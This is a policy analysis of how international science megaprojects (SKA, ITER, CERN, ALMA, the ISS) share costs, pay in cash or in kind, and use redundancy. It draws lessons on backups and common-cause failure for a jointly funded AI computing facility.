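The SKA's planners originally wanted a single site. By August 2006 they had narrowed the choice to Australia and South Africa, and most people involved expected Australia to win. The final decision slipped from 2008 to 2010 and then to 2012, partly because governments wanted to discuss funding and governance alongside the site.

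Meanwhile, both countries hedged by starting to build telescopes that would still be valuable to science if their bids to host the SKA failed. Australia started on ASKAP and South Africa on MeerKAT.

In 2009 the project's scientific committee considered building everything in one country, or putting the low-frequency telescope in one and the higher-frequency telescope in the other. It estimated that splitting them would add about €200 million in infrastructure costs and raise running costs, and warned that it might hamper the study of short-lived radio sources.

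The project's members nevertheless chose both sites in May 2012. The money the two countries had already put into their own telescopes was a significant argument for the split, and by then the overriding concern was to keep both countries involved. Engineering News' *Square Kilometre Array project, South Africa and Australia* reported that the project would now cost more than the €1.5 billion first expected, because two countries would host it.

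### Why neither telescope can replace the other

SKA-Low, in Western Australia, covers frequencies from 50 to 350 megahertz (MHz). SKA-Mid, in South Africa, covers 350 MHz to 15.4 gigahertz. Their ranges do not overlap, and SKAO calls the pair "Complementary by design".

Hydrogen gas, for example, gives off radio waves at 1,420 MHz. The expansion of the universe has stretched the waves from the time of the first galaxies so much that they reach Earth at less than about 200 MHz, where only SKA-Low can detect them. If a fire closed SKA-Low, the South African dishes could continue their own observations but could not take over this work. Plans for a second phase also put all the dishes in Africa and all the low-frequency antennas in Australia, according to Engineering News' *Square Kilometre Array project, Africa and Australia*.

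The two sites therefore do different work and provide no redundancy. A local disaster would still leave one telescope working, but the full project depends on two construction sites, two power supplies and two host governments.

Each telescope has spare capacity. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, explains that an array can observe with only a subset of its antennas. If one of 197 dishes breaks, the telescope can keep observing with the other 196 and is only slightly less sensitive.

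### Regional data centres

The project's third layer is computing. Processors will first reduce the huge volume of raw data from each telescope and turn it into images. Participating countries are building a network of regional centres to help astronomers analyse the results.

The rules for this layer are looser than those for the telescopes. The network's programme lead details the resources it needs for the next 12 months and gives a rougher forecast for the three years after that. A Resource Board then endorses what the countries offer and, in SKAO's wording, will "seek to resolve mismatches" between what the network has requested and what is available. If the offers fall short, an astronomer could have telescope time but too little computing to use it. The regional centres resemble a shared AI facility more than any other part of the SKA does, but members' commitments to them are the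 least binding.

### Members and money in 2026

China became the observatory's seventh member in 2021. Switzerland, Spain, Canada, Germany, India and Sweden followed between 2022 and 2025. President Macron announced in May 2021 that France would join, after a unanimous Council decision reported in Cavallaro's *SKA Observatory to welcome France as new member* (2021). France signed an accession agreement in 2022 but became a member only on 4 June 2026, according to SKAO's *France becomes the 14th member state of SKA Observatory* (2026). The observatory still had 14 member states when its Council met in July, according to CSIRO's *SKA Council Meeting at SKAO headquarters in July 2026* (2026).

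In 2025, when France was not yet a full member, SKAO chose the French computing company Bull to supply the hardware that will process data from both telescopes.

Construction is late. An early version of SKAO's *Scientific Timeline* had the full design complete within 70 months of 1 July 2021, by May 2027. The dates below come from the document's February 2025 schedule. A station is a group of 256 antennas.

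| Stage | SKA-Mid, South Africa | SKA-Low, Australia |
|---|---|---|
| AA2, during which test observations for scientists begin | 64 dishes, end of 2027 | 68 stations, end of 2026 |
| AA*, the planned pause | 144 dishes, third quarter of 2028 | 307 stations, second quarter of 2028 |
| AA4, the full design | 197 dishes, no date | 512 stations, no date |

SKA-Low's first four stations passed their final tests in July 2025, according to Neuweiler's *Milestone moment as SKA-Low completes first stage of delivery*. SKA-Mid is further behind. By June 2026 it could combine signals from separate dishes, a step towards a first image, according to *SKA Status Update*, which Twum (2026) presented at a technical conference.

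SKAO's *Investigation into whistleblower claims* (2025) attributes the recent delays to "programmatic, not financial, reasons". It also covers an employee's allegation that someone had misappropriated about £11.8 million. The Council's chair hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm upheld none of the allegations. The firm also does other work for SKAO, which said the two teams had been kept strictly apart.

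The last stage has no date because the members have not committed enough money for the full design. Unless SKAO secures the rest in time, it plans to pause at AA*, with 73% of the dishes and 60% of the stations. It cannot make existing members pay the difference. A partly built array is still more useful than most partly built machines would be, and SKAO expects both telescopes to match or exceed the sensitivity of comparable instruments as early as AA2.

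New members are one possible source of the missing money, but each will expect contracts in return, and SKAO has already allocated most of the construction work.

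## Is it better to pay in parts or in cash?

Members of SKA and CERN pay mostly in cash, whereas ITER's partners agreed to deliver most of their fusion reactor as finished parts. These projects suggest that cash is better for components that must fit together closely, and that payment in kind does much less harm when each component can work on its own.

### How ITER's partners divided the reactor

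ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped steel chamber in which magnets will hold hydrogen at ten times the temperature of the Sun's core, so that its atoms fuse and release energy. The chamber, called the vacuum vessel, is made of nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres tall and weighing 440 tonnes.

Europe and Japan both wanted to host the ITER fusion reactor, and by December 2003 the negotiations were deadlocked. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) sets out what Europe offered to get the reactor built in France. Europe and Japan would each put €339 million into joint fusion research in Japan. Europe would support a Japanese candidate for director-general and accept more Japanese staff than Japan's share justified. It would also let Japanese suppliers make some of the parts Europe owed, worth about 10% of construction costs.

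The partners described the split as 50% for Europe and 10% for each of the other six. This adds up to 110% because it includes a 10% reserve, which the partners would share in the same proportions if they all agreed to release it. Europe pays five elevenths of the estimated cost, or 45.5%, and the others pay one eleventh each, or 9.1%. Once the reactor is running, Europe's share of the costs will fall to 34%. Japan and the United States will pay 13% each and the other four 10% each.

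The 2006 plan was for partners to provide more than 80% of construction resources in kind. The ITER Organization, the central body that will assemble and run the reactor, puts the figure at 90%. The partners divided the components into about 90 packages, and each partner set up a domestic agency, legally independent of the ITER Organization, to supply its share. For each package, the agency and the ITER Organization agree on the specifications, and the agency then hires a manufacturer. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, receives its budget from the European Union and runs its own tenders.

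Wages and exchange rates differ too much for the partners to compare their spending directly, so they created an accounting currency, the ITER Organization's Unit of Account. Each part has an agreed value in these units, which counts towards the supplier's share whatever the part costs to make. Two partners that supply identical parts get equal credit, even if one spends twice as much.

The units keep the shares stable but are a poor guide to actual costs. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reported that the US Department of Energy had estimates of $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion for its 9.1% share, which differed mostly because of contingency allowances. If every partner's costs were as high, even the lower figure would imply about $43 billion for the whole reactor, compared with the usual estimate of at least €16 billion. The comparison is rough because the American figure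 included $1 billion for expected delays. GAO concluded that the department could not use its estimates as a firm baseline, partly because they depended on an unreliable international schedule.

### Why several countries made the same parts

Choosing one supplier for each technology would have been more efficient. But according to Science (2014), every partner wanted its own firms to gain experience in what might become a lucrative industry. Factories in six countries made the superconducting cable for the magnets. Japan made nine of the 19 large coils that go around the vessel, and Europe made the other ten. Japan also made the steel cases for all 19, so it had to ship ten of them to Europe.

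The vacuum vessel was the most troublesome case. The partners originally gave seven of its sectors to Europe and two to South Korea. Bernard Bigot, a French research administrator, became ITER's director-general in 2015. That year he explained in *Pull together for fusion* that the two suppliers used different manufacturing techniques and tolerances, and that each had to make mock-ups and validate its own methods. The ITER Organization would then have to join their work into a single vessel.

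Design changes were also difficult. The central team had to settle each one with the domestic agency and its manufacturer, and a change to one component often affected others made by other partners. Bigot wrote that this back-and-forth had already cost tens of millions of euros. When problems arose, the partners argued about who should pay.

### How the ITER Council decides

Formally, ITER's governing council can settle many disputes by a vote. During construction, Europe has three votes and the six other partners have one each, and a decision needs six of the nine votes. Europe can therefore block a decision with the support of any one partner, but the six others can outvote Europe if they all agree.

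The most important decisions need unanimity, which gives each partner a formal veto. These include the total budget, changes to the cost shares, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members, according to the treaty text published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). The council can move a component from one partner to another only with the consent of the partners concerned. Europe, as host, has a veto on safety and licensing.

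The treaty also requires an outside review of ITER's management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the 2013 review, which warned that the project "could drift out of control". According to Science, his team found that the council acted only unanimously, even where the rules allowed a vote, with a devastating effect on cost and schedule. The project also had too many managers, partly because the nationalities of its staff had to match the funding shares.

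Science reported that domestic agencies in conflict with central management sometimes went behind its back to their delegates on the council. Robert Iotti, the American who chaired the council, told the journal, "Inefficiencies were built in with the full consent of the parties." By then the expected completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020, and few people believed the new date.

In February 2014, the council approved reforms in response to all the review's recommendations. Bigot took the job a year later on condition that he have authority over the whole project. He created joint teams to solve technical problems and a board on which the central managers and the heads of the domestic agencies met at least once a month.

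Bigot also asked for a reserve fund that he could spend himself. In his experience, an industrial project needed a reserve of about 20% of fabrication costs, and he called it naive not to have set one up much earlier. The partners had provided for a 10% reserve in 2006, but it was little use for urgent problems because all seven had to agree to release it.

### Which delays came from the sharing rules

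The sharing rules clearly caused some of ITER's delays, including the repeated validation work and the slow negotiation of design changes. They probably made other delays worse. Builders finished one of the site's largest buildings, a hall for making magnets up to 24 metres across, in December 2011, but it was still idle in 2015 because the contracts for its tools were late. Any project can place orders late, but a director with a common budget could have placed these orders directly.

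Other delays came from the difficulty of building the machine. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), Europe's five sectors took more than 2 million hours of work and 750 kilometres of welding, with tolerances of less than a few millimetres. A single company paid in cash to build all nine sectors would have faced the same difficulty, although it could have applied lessons from each sector to the next.

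In 2022, engineers found that the edges of the first vessel sectors deviated from their specified shape, which would have made the sectors hard to weld together, and that pipes cooling the reactor's thermal shields had cracked. Workers had to remove a module they had already installed. All the sectors then on site came from South Korea, so differences between Korean and European methods cannot explain the misshapen edges. These were manufacturing faults that a cash-funded project might also have had.

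National budgets caused delays too. For 2015 the US government asked Congress for $150 million for ITER, $49 million less than Congress had approved the year before. The head of the American project office warned that the lower amount would delay the work. Cash contributions would have been just as vulnerable to cuts.

Splitting the vessel between two suppliers did allow one to take over work from the other. In 2016 South Korea agreed to make two of Europe's seven sectors, which would have been much harder if it had not already been making its own. It delivered its four sectors between 2020 and November 2024. Europe delivered all five of its sectors in the two years to October 2026, and the head of its agency said it had built on lessons from the Korean work.

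### ITER since 2024

In June 2024, the ITER Organization replaced its target of switching on the reactor in 2025 with a new plan that added about €5 billion to the cost and delayed research until 2034. The plan schedules the first fusion reactions for 2035, using only deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

Assembly has since gone well. Each module combines a vessel sector with two magnet coils and thermal shields. Workers installed the sixth in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed in late November. Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026) reports that all the large parts for the reactor's core are on site and that the last two modules should be in place by the second quarter of 2027.

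ITER is ahead of schedule, but it reset that schedule only two years ago, so this is modest evidence of recovery. Still, the same partners are supplying the same parts, which suggests that better management can make up for some of the weaknesses of payment in kind. The hardest test of how well the sectors fit is still to come. Twelve robots must weld them into one vessel without distorting it (Hochwarth, 2026, *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*).

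### How CERN raises its money

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), ties contributions to national income. Every three years the council sets each member's share based on its average income over the latest three years with available figures. The council can cap any one country's share of a programme and reduce the contributions of poorer members. A country that joins late must pay towards the equipment it will share, which reduces the other members' contributions.

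Because each of the 25 members has one vote, a decision that needs two-thirds of them all requires 17.

| | ITER | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Main form of payment | Parts | Cash |
| Basis of shares | Negotiated: Europe 5/11 of construction, six others 1/11 each | National income, reviewed every three years |
| Votes | Europe three, others one each (during construction) | One per member |
| Budget | Unanimity for the total, weighted vote for each year's budget | Two-thirds of members voting |
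| Choice of director-general | Unanimity | Two-thirds of all members |
| New members | Unanimity | Unanimity |
| Who buys the main components | The partners' domestic agencies | The laboratory |
| Who pays if a component costs more than expected | Normally the partner that supplies it | All members, through the common budget |

A single CERN member cannot block the budget. A member loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined, unless the council decides that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. Two-thirds of the members can expel a country that does not meet its obligations.

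Hoos and Irgens, who help run a network of European AI laboratories, attribute CERN's success partly to substantial, stable funding under a binding treaty. The treaty cannot fully explain that success, because ITER has one too. CERN members can also leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which they give notice, so their willingness to keep paying must depend on more than legal obligation.

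CERN's members paid in cash, but its main collider, the LHC, still started about three years later than they had planned when they approved it, in 2008. ITER's delay is much longer, at almost two decades, but the projects differed in more than how their partners paid. In Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*, Bigot pointed out that CERN's members were European, culturally similar and used the same standards, whereas ITER had to agree on standards with suppliers in countries such as South Korea, India and China. CERN also had decades of experience in building accelerators, while ITER had to create its laboratory and its design at the same time.

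### CERN's detectors are built in kind

CERN's own experiments also weaken the case against payment in kind. The LHC's particles collide inside detectors, including ATLAS and CMS, which can check each other's results. Universities and research institutes in dozens of countries built most of the detectors' parts with money from their own governments. CERN supplied the site, the accelerator and a small share of the detectors' cost.

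Payment in kind probably worked better here because the physicists who built the detectors would also use the data, so they had a strong reason to make the whole instrument work. A detector also has layers that do different jobs, and specialist teams can test them separately before assembly. The detectors still needed careful coordination, but their builders could rely on an established laboratory with its own money.

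### Why ALMA has three makes of antenna

ALMA, a radio telescope at 5,000 metres in Chile, has 66 antennas from three manufacturers, though its partners had intended to buy a single design.

In 2003 Europe and North America agreed to split the telescope's $552 million cost equally. The plan included 64 antennas, each 12 metres across, estimated to cost $228 million. *Contentious Matters*, a chapter of a history of the telescope, explains that an array of differently designed antennas would need more spare parts, more training for mechanics and more than one control system. The different designs could also introduce different errors into the same observation.

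The partners nevertheless ordered separate prototypes from American, European and Japanese suppliers. *ALMA Prototype Antenna Contracts Awarded*, a 2000 announcement by the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO), said that only one of the first two designs would go into production. As Japan prepared to join, Brown (2001), who had chaired the American committee that chose a prototype, warned that sharing the purchase among three partners would increase the risk.

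By April 2005 tests had shown that both the American and the European designs met the specifications. But the lowest price was more than double the budget, mainly because steel and oil had become expensive. Europe and North America reduced their joint order to 50. North America bought its half from Vertex, an American company. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which was buying for Europe, was about to choose Vertex's German subsidiary.

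Italy's delegates objected, and at one point threatened to leave ESO if the contract did not go to AEM, a consortium of French, Italian and German companies. On 16 September 2005 an ESO committee heard that Vertex would win as things stood. Four days later AEM cut its price below Vertex's, and it won the contract. The history reports no evidence that anyone had leaked confidential information.

Japan joined with a contribution worth $180 million and a 25% share. It provided antennas and a computer to combine the signals from its own group of smaller dishes, although the main computer could have handled all 66 antennas. According to the history, benefits for Japanese industry played a role in the negotiations.

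| Manufacturer | Partner | Antennas | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex | North America | 25 of 12 metres | $183.1 million |
| AEM | Europe | 25 of 12 metres | Not published |
| Mitsubishi Electric | Japan | 4 of 12 metres, 12 of 7 metres | Part of Japan's $180 million contribution (2000 prices) |

An American review in January 2006 estimated that using two designs for the 50 antennas would add $8 million to the project's cost, about the price of one antenna. That figure excluded the higher price North America paid because Vertex had to spread its fixed costs over 25 antennas instead of 50. The reviewers also expected running costs to rise by 10%. An ALMA working document from 2005 estimated that analysing the data would take one or two more full-time staff.

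After ten years, the increase in running costs was much smaller than the reviewers had expected, and software handled the differences between the antennas well. Competition may have saved Europe money, since AEM won only by offering a lower price. But the duplication damaged trust between some European and American managers.

ALMA could accommodate this duplication because each antenna is a separate machine. Its partners had to agree on performance and on how the antennas connected to the rest of the telescope, but Vertex and AEM did not have to build antennas that fit together.

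### The case for paying in parts

Payment in kind appeals to governments mainly because it keeps taxpayers' money at home. Bigot listed further benefits, such as new jobs, trained specialists, stronger national industries and commercial spin-offs, but still concluded that, for ITER, "the costs outweigh the benefits". However, he ran the organisation that had to deal with the costs, while most of the benefits went to the partners' own economies, so their governments might reasonably have weighed the two differently.

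Payment in kind also protects partners from one another's overruns. If an American magnet costs twice as much as planned, the United States normally pays the difference, whereas CERN's members would share it. This protection is incomplete, because a late part can delay everyone, which costs money.

The strongest political argument for paying in parts is that some partners might not have joined otherwise. The seven governments behind ITER, several of them rivals, might not have agreed to send billions of euros to a common budget in France. A partner whose factories make essential parts is also harder to exclude. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for the European Union, which still relies on Russian expertise and technology at ITER despite its sanctions. This dependence holds the project together, but it can also give a partner a de facto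 veto.

Even a project whose partners contribute parts needs plenty of cash to pay assembly workers and repair crews. In 2023, the ITER Organization received €541 million in cash and €82 million in kind. These figures do not contradict the nine-tenths estimate for construction as a whole, because deliveries vary from year to year.

The SKA's approach may be a better compromise. Firms in member countries get most of the work, but the observatory signs the contracts, so it can deal directly with a late or faulty supplier.

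For a jointly funded AI cluster, the safest contribution in kind would be something that works on its own, such as a complete data centre with its own power supply. It would be riskier for each partner to supply its own make of chip or network equipment for a single training run, because all the chips must exchange results throughout the run. The partners would do better to buy that equipment from a common budget.

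## When does a second copy lower the risk of failure?

South Korea's factories could take over making two of Europe's ITER vessel sectors, but neither SKA telescope can replace the other. Even a true backup may add little protection if the same cause can make both units fail.

### Independent failures and shared ones

Suppose a project has n units, such as rockets, suppliers or whole data centres, and any one of them could do the job alone. Each unit fails with probability p in a given period. If the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely, the chance that all n units fail is pⁿ. If p is 10%, the chance is 1% with two units and 0.1% with three.

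Real units usually have something in common, such as a power line or a design. A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that disables the main unit and its backup together. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that strike every unit at once. The chance of losing all the units is then roughly

βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

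The first term is the chance that a shared cause makes every unit fail, and the second is the chance that they all fail separately. If p is 10% and β is 20%, each unit has a 2% chance of failing from a shared cause and an 8% chance of failing on its own. Two units fail together about 2.6% of the time (0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264), and adding more copies cannot bring the risk below 2%.

| Units | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β at 20% | At least one fails, if independent |
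|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 34% |

When units can fail from shared causes, the second unit lowers the risk of failure by more than seven percentage points and the third by only about half a point. After that, money is better spent on reducing what the units have in common. Two units with β at 10% fail together 1.8% of the time, a lower rate than any number of units can reach with β at 20%.

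β is hard to estimate. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* notes that much of the method comes from nuclear power. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, advises looking for components with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. PTC's software manual *Common Cause Failure Models* explains that the beta-factor model also ignores partial failures, such as when one cause disables two units out of three. American nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, which give each possible number of simultaneous failures its own probability. Engineers estimate those probabilities from a database of past failures, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* by Ma, Zhang and colleagues. A first-of-its-kind project has no such record, so its β is closer to a guess.

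### When one failure is enough to cause harm

The pⁿ formula, adjusted for shared causes, gives the chance that a project with true backups fails to deliver, because the project still delivers if one unit survives. Harmful failure usually follows a different formula, because one failed unit can be enough to cause the harm. A thief, for example, needs to steal a model's weights from only one site. If each of n independent units has a chance p of causing the harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10%, adding a second unit raises the total risk from 10% to 19%.

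Shared causes make this increase smaller. With β at 20%, the total for two units is about 17%, because some failures would affect both units at once.

Which formula applies depends on whether one failure is enough to cause the bad outcome. Completing the full SKA requires both telescopes, so a second site raises its risk of delivery failure. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, gives a more extreme case in which all 100 steps of a production process have to work. If each step is 99% reliable, the process succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

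The chance that all safeguards against harm fail can follow pⁿ. If a thief must get past two independent locks, each with a 10% chance of failing, both fail 1% of the time. A second lock therefore lowers the risk of theft, but a second copy of what the locks protect raises it by giving thieves another target.

Some machines can fail in both ways, so they may have a best number of units. In *When Failure is an Option*, a study of redundancy in aviation, Downer (2009) imagines an aircraft that can fly on a single engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With one engine, the aircraft would be lost on 10% of flights. With two, the risk falls to 2.8%, but with four it rises to 3.9%, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Boeing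 has used similar reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines.

### Programs written separately that failed together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether using separate teams protects against design mistakes. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides whether radar echoes justify launching an interceptor missile. The students worked separately and wrote 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

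Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. About half of the faults affected two or more programs, and the shared faults that were analysed all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

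Still, a second program would have helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, and that an average pair failed together about 13 times. Independent pairs would have failed together less than once. A second program therefore made total failure about 50 times rarer, while the simple formula predicted nearly 2,000 times. No case made all 27 programs fail, so the beta-factor model would have overestimated the risk of total failure in a large group.

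A user who receives two different answers also has to know which is right. Running three programs and accepting the majority's answer is one solution, but the system can then fail when only two of them are wrong. If each independently has a 10% chance of error, the system fails up to 2.8% of the time, compared with a 0.1% chance that all three are wrong.

The programs in the experiment were at most about 1,000 lines long, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other software. They advised against relying on the technique where lives were at stake until there was more evidence. Cost also limited its use, since several versions cost several times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply, although similar models may well make the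 same mistakes.

### Why independence is hard to demonstrate

Safety-critical equipment fails too rarely for engineers to measure how often two units fail together by testing them as a pair. American aviation regulators want a safety-critical element to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and a single pair would take more than 100,000 years to run for that long. Manufacturers instead test each part for a practical length of time and multiply the probabilities. If a part has one chance in 10,000 of failing, two independent parts have one chance in 100 million of both failing. Downer objects that this calculation assumes the independence that nobody has been able to measure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, raise the same objection about separately written programs.

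Accidents have revealed links that designers had missed. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. Engineers had considered this so unlikely that pilots learned to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because a number was too large for its software to handle. Its backup ran the same software and shut down within milliseconds. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, the link was the maintenance crew, who had left the same seals out of all three engines.

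Designers can make such links less likely by using units that work differently. Some aircraft, for example, measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite signals. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans must not let the same person do the same maintenance job on both engines. According to Downer, experiments suggest that differently designed units are safer than identical ones, but less safe than independent units would be.

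Deciding which differences between the copies are enough also takes judgement. American and European regulators had identically worded rules on separating the 747-400's backup wiring but interpreted them differently, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the approval process.

Someone or something has to notice a failure and switch to the backup, which adds a new way to fail. In 1989 one engine of a British Midland 737 failed in flight. The pilots shut down the other engine, which was working, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England.

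Downer does not conclude that redundancy is useless. Airliners are generally as safe as regulators predict, but he attributes this mainly to long experience with similar earlier designs. People building a new kind of facility have less experience to go on, so they should trust the multiplied probabilities less.

### Overlap between teams and agencies

Martin Landau, an American scholar of public administration, made the classic case for overlap in government in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He argued that a modest amount of duplication between agencies could make an organisation far more reliable than any of its parts, although administrators tended to regard any duplication as waste. His opening example was an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger, when something was wrong with the rudder but the pilot could compensate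 with other parts of the aircraft.

He took that claim from the mathematics of unreliable computer components, so it depends heavily on the copies failing independently. His other argument is more robust. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his view that every plan is an experiment, and that an agency with only one plan has nothing to compare it with. He wanted agencies to pursue several competing strategies separately and at the same time. The blog's own example is SpaceX, whose Falcon 9 showed that a launch could cost less than $100 million when the Defense Department was paying more than $400 million on average.

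Comparing two teams' work can reveal errors as long as the teams sometimes make different mistakes, even if their failures are not independent. It will not reveal a mistake they have both made.

People also behave differently when they know they have a backup. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied this to proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that extra units make a system more complex and can introduce a fault that disables all of them. More guards also raise the chance that at least one is secretly helping the attackers, by the same 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ formula. Guards may put in less effort if they expect their colleagues to make it up, which Sagan calls social shirking, and people who feel protected may take more risks. Downer sees something similar in the 1986 Challenger disaster. NASA knew that the seals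 on the space shuttle's boosters were unreliable, but each had a backup, and managers kept launching until both failed.

How much these effects matter depends on the numbers. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, examines his model of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards and useless with six. Bunn found it more plausible that each new guard would reduce everyone's effectiveness by a percentage of its current level. If that reduction is 15%, the force's effectiveness peaks at a higher level than in Sagan's model, with more guards, and then declines slowly. If it is 5%, the force's effectiveness rises to almost 100% and stays there for any realistic number of guards.

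Bunn added that a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task, so that one traitor cannot act alone. He wanted evidence from mock attacks, because theory could not settle how strong the shirking was. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported Sagan on shared faults and shirking, but did not find that extra risk-taking made the system backfire. Like theory, a simulation depends on its assumptions, so mock attacks would be better evidence.

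The governments in a joint project may shirk, each assuming that another is paying for the backup or checking that it works.

### Several cheap attempts, then a choice

Duplication can also help a project find the right design before it commits most of its money. In a 1959 RAND paper, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson recommended that the US Air Force run competing projects in the early, cheaper stages of development. He published a fuller version in 1961.

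Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through Nelson's example of a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force tests its prototypes, develops one good design and drops the rest. If none is good, it has to develop a poor one.

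| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype saves more than it costs, because it reduces the chance of ending up with a poor design from 60% to 36%. If each month of delay costs $1 million, it is best to build three at once.

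Scherer added a plan that Nelson had not considered: building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. This plan is the cheapest but also the slowest. It is a better bargain than building two prototypes at once only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Trying designs in turn also becomes more attractive if each team can learn from the previous attempt.

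The atomic bomb project used parallel development. American authorities initially backed five ways of producing the explosive material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so choosing only one early on could easily have been a mistake.

Nelson thought this approach made most sense when the advance was large, the best design was uncertain and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. It also requires someone with the power to reject the weaker designs. ALMA's partners paid for competing antenna prototypes, as Nelson would have advised, but then put all three suppliers' designs into production.

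### Tests for a proposed second copy

Before they pay for duplication, partners could ask the following questions.

1. Can the second unit do the whole job, and has anyone recently made it do so? An idle backup can break without anyone noticing. In 1995 American regulators criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control for this reason, because its spare part was so rarely in use.
2. What do the units share? If half of all failures come from shared causes, a second copy removes slightly less than half of the risk, even when each unit is fairly reliable.
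3. Could one unit cause serious harm by itself? If so, the partners should count the added risk of harm against the gain in reliability, and consider duplicating the safeguards instead.
4. Is there new money for it? Suppose that splitting one budget between two units raises each unit's chance of failure from 10% to 30%. With β at 20%, both would fail almost 12% of the time, which is worse than having one properly funded unit.
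5. Would failure cost enough to justify the expense? In the example with p at 10% and β at 20%, a backup that does nothing else is worth buying only if failure would cost about 14 times as much as the backup. A second unit that does useful work in the meantime has a much lower bar to clear.
6. If the copies are competing designs, who will choose between them, and when? The partners should agree on this before each design has a factory and a government behind it.

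## What happened when a joint project lost a part it depended on?

Since the 1990s, the partners in the International Space Station have had to do without a promised module, a crew vehicle, several cargo ships and a launch pad. Astronauts have nevertheless lived on the station continuously since November 2000. The backups that kept it running were mostly vehicles of a different design that were already in use, rather than the modules NASA ordered specifically as backups, which never flew.

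### The module that Russia delivered late

Drag from thin air gradually lowers the International Space Station's orbit, so engines must regularly push it back up. Russia had agreed to supply those engines and their fuel. Its most important contribution was Zvezda, or the Service Module, which steers the station and contains its first living quarters. In autumn 1996, Russia told NASA that it lacked the money to finish Zvezda for its planned launch in April 1998, according to RussianSpaceWeb, a site run by Anatoly Zak, a specialist in the Russian space programme. Zvezda launched in July 2000, more than two years late, and the first long-term crew could not move in until that November.

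NASA's backup was the Interim Control Module, based on a spacecraft the US Naval Research Laboratory had already flown. The laboratory's *NRL Revamping Control Module for NASA Space Station* (1997) explains that engineers would adapt the spacecraft to steer the station and raise its orbit. FlightGlobal gave the module's price as $210 million.

The backup module had a different design from Zvezda, and NASA would control it, but it had no living quarters and was not ready in time. NASA expected to have it ready in December 2000, but Zarya, the station's first module, was designed to last only 16½ months on its own, until about April. If Zvezda's launch had failed in July, the ageing Zarya would have had to keep the station in orbit for another five months, with whatever help visiting shuttles could give.

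The project also had organisational problems. Graham (2013), in *Working with Nuts Running Loose*, recalls being NASA's senior manager at the laboratory. He thought a written agreement on expectations would have prevented many of the design and integration problems of the next two years.

NASA halted the project once Zvezda was working. *NASA Puts One Space Station Propulsion Vehicle on Ice* (Cowing, 2000) reported that NASA issued the order on 30 October 2000 and would pay the laboratory $50,000 a month for unstaffed storage. Stopping early saved $100 million, according to *Acquisition of the Space Station Propulsion Module* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2001).

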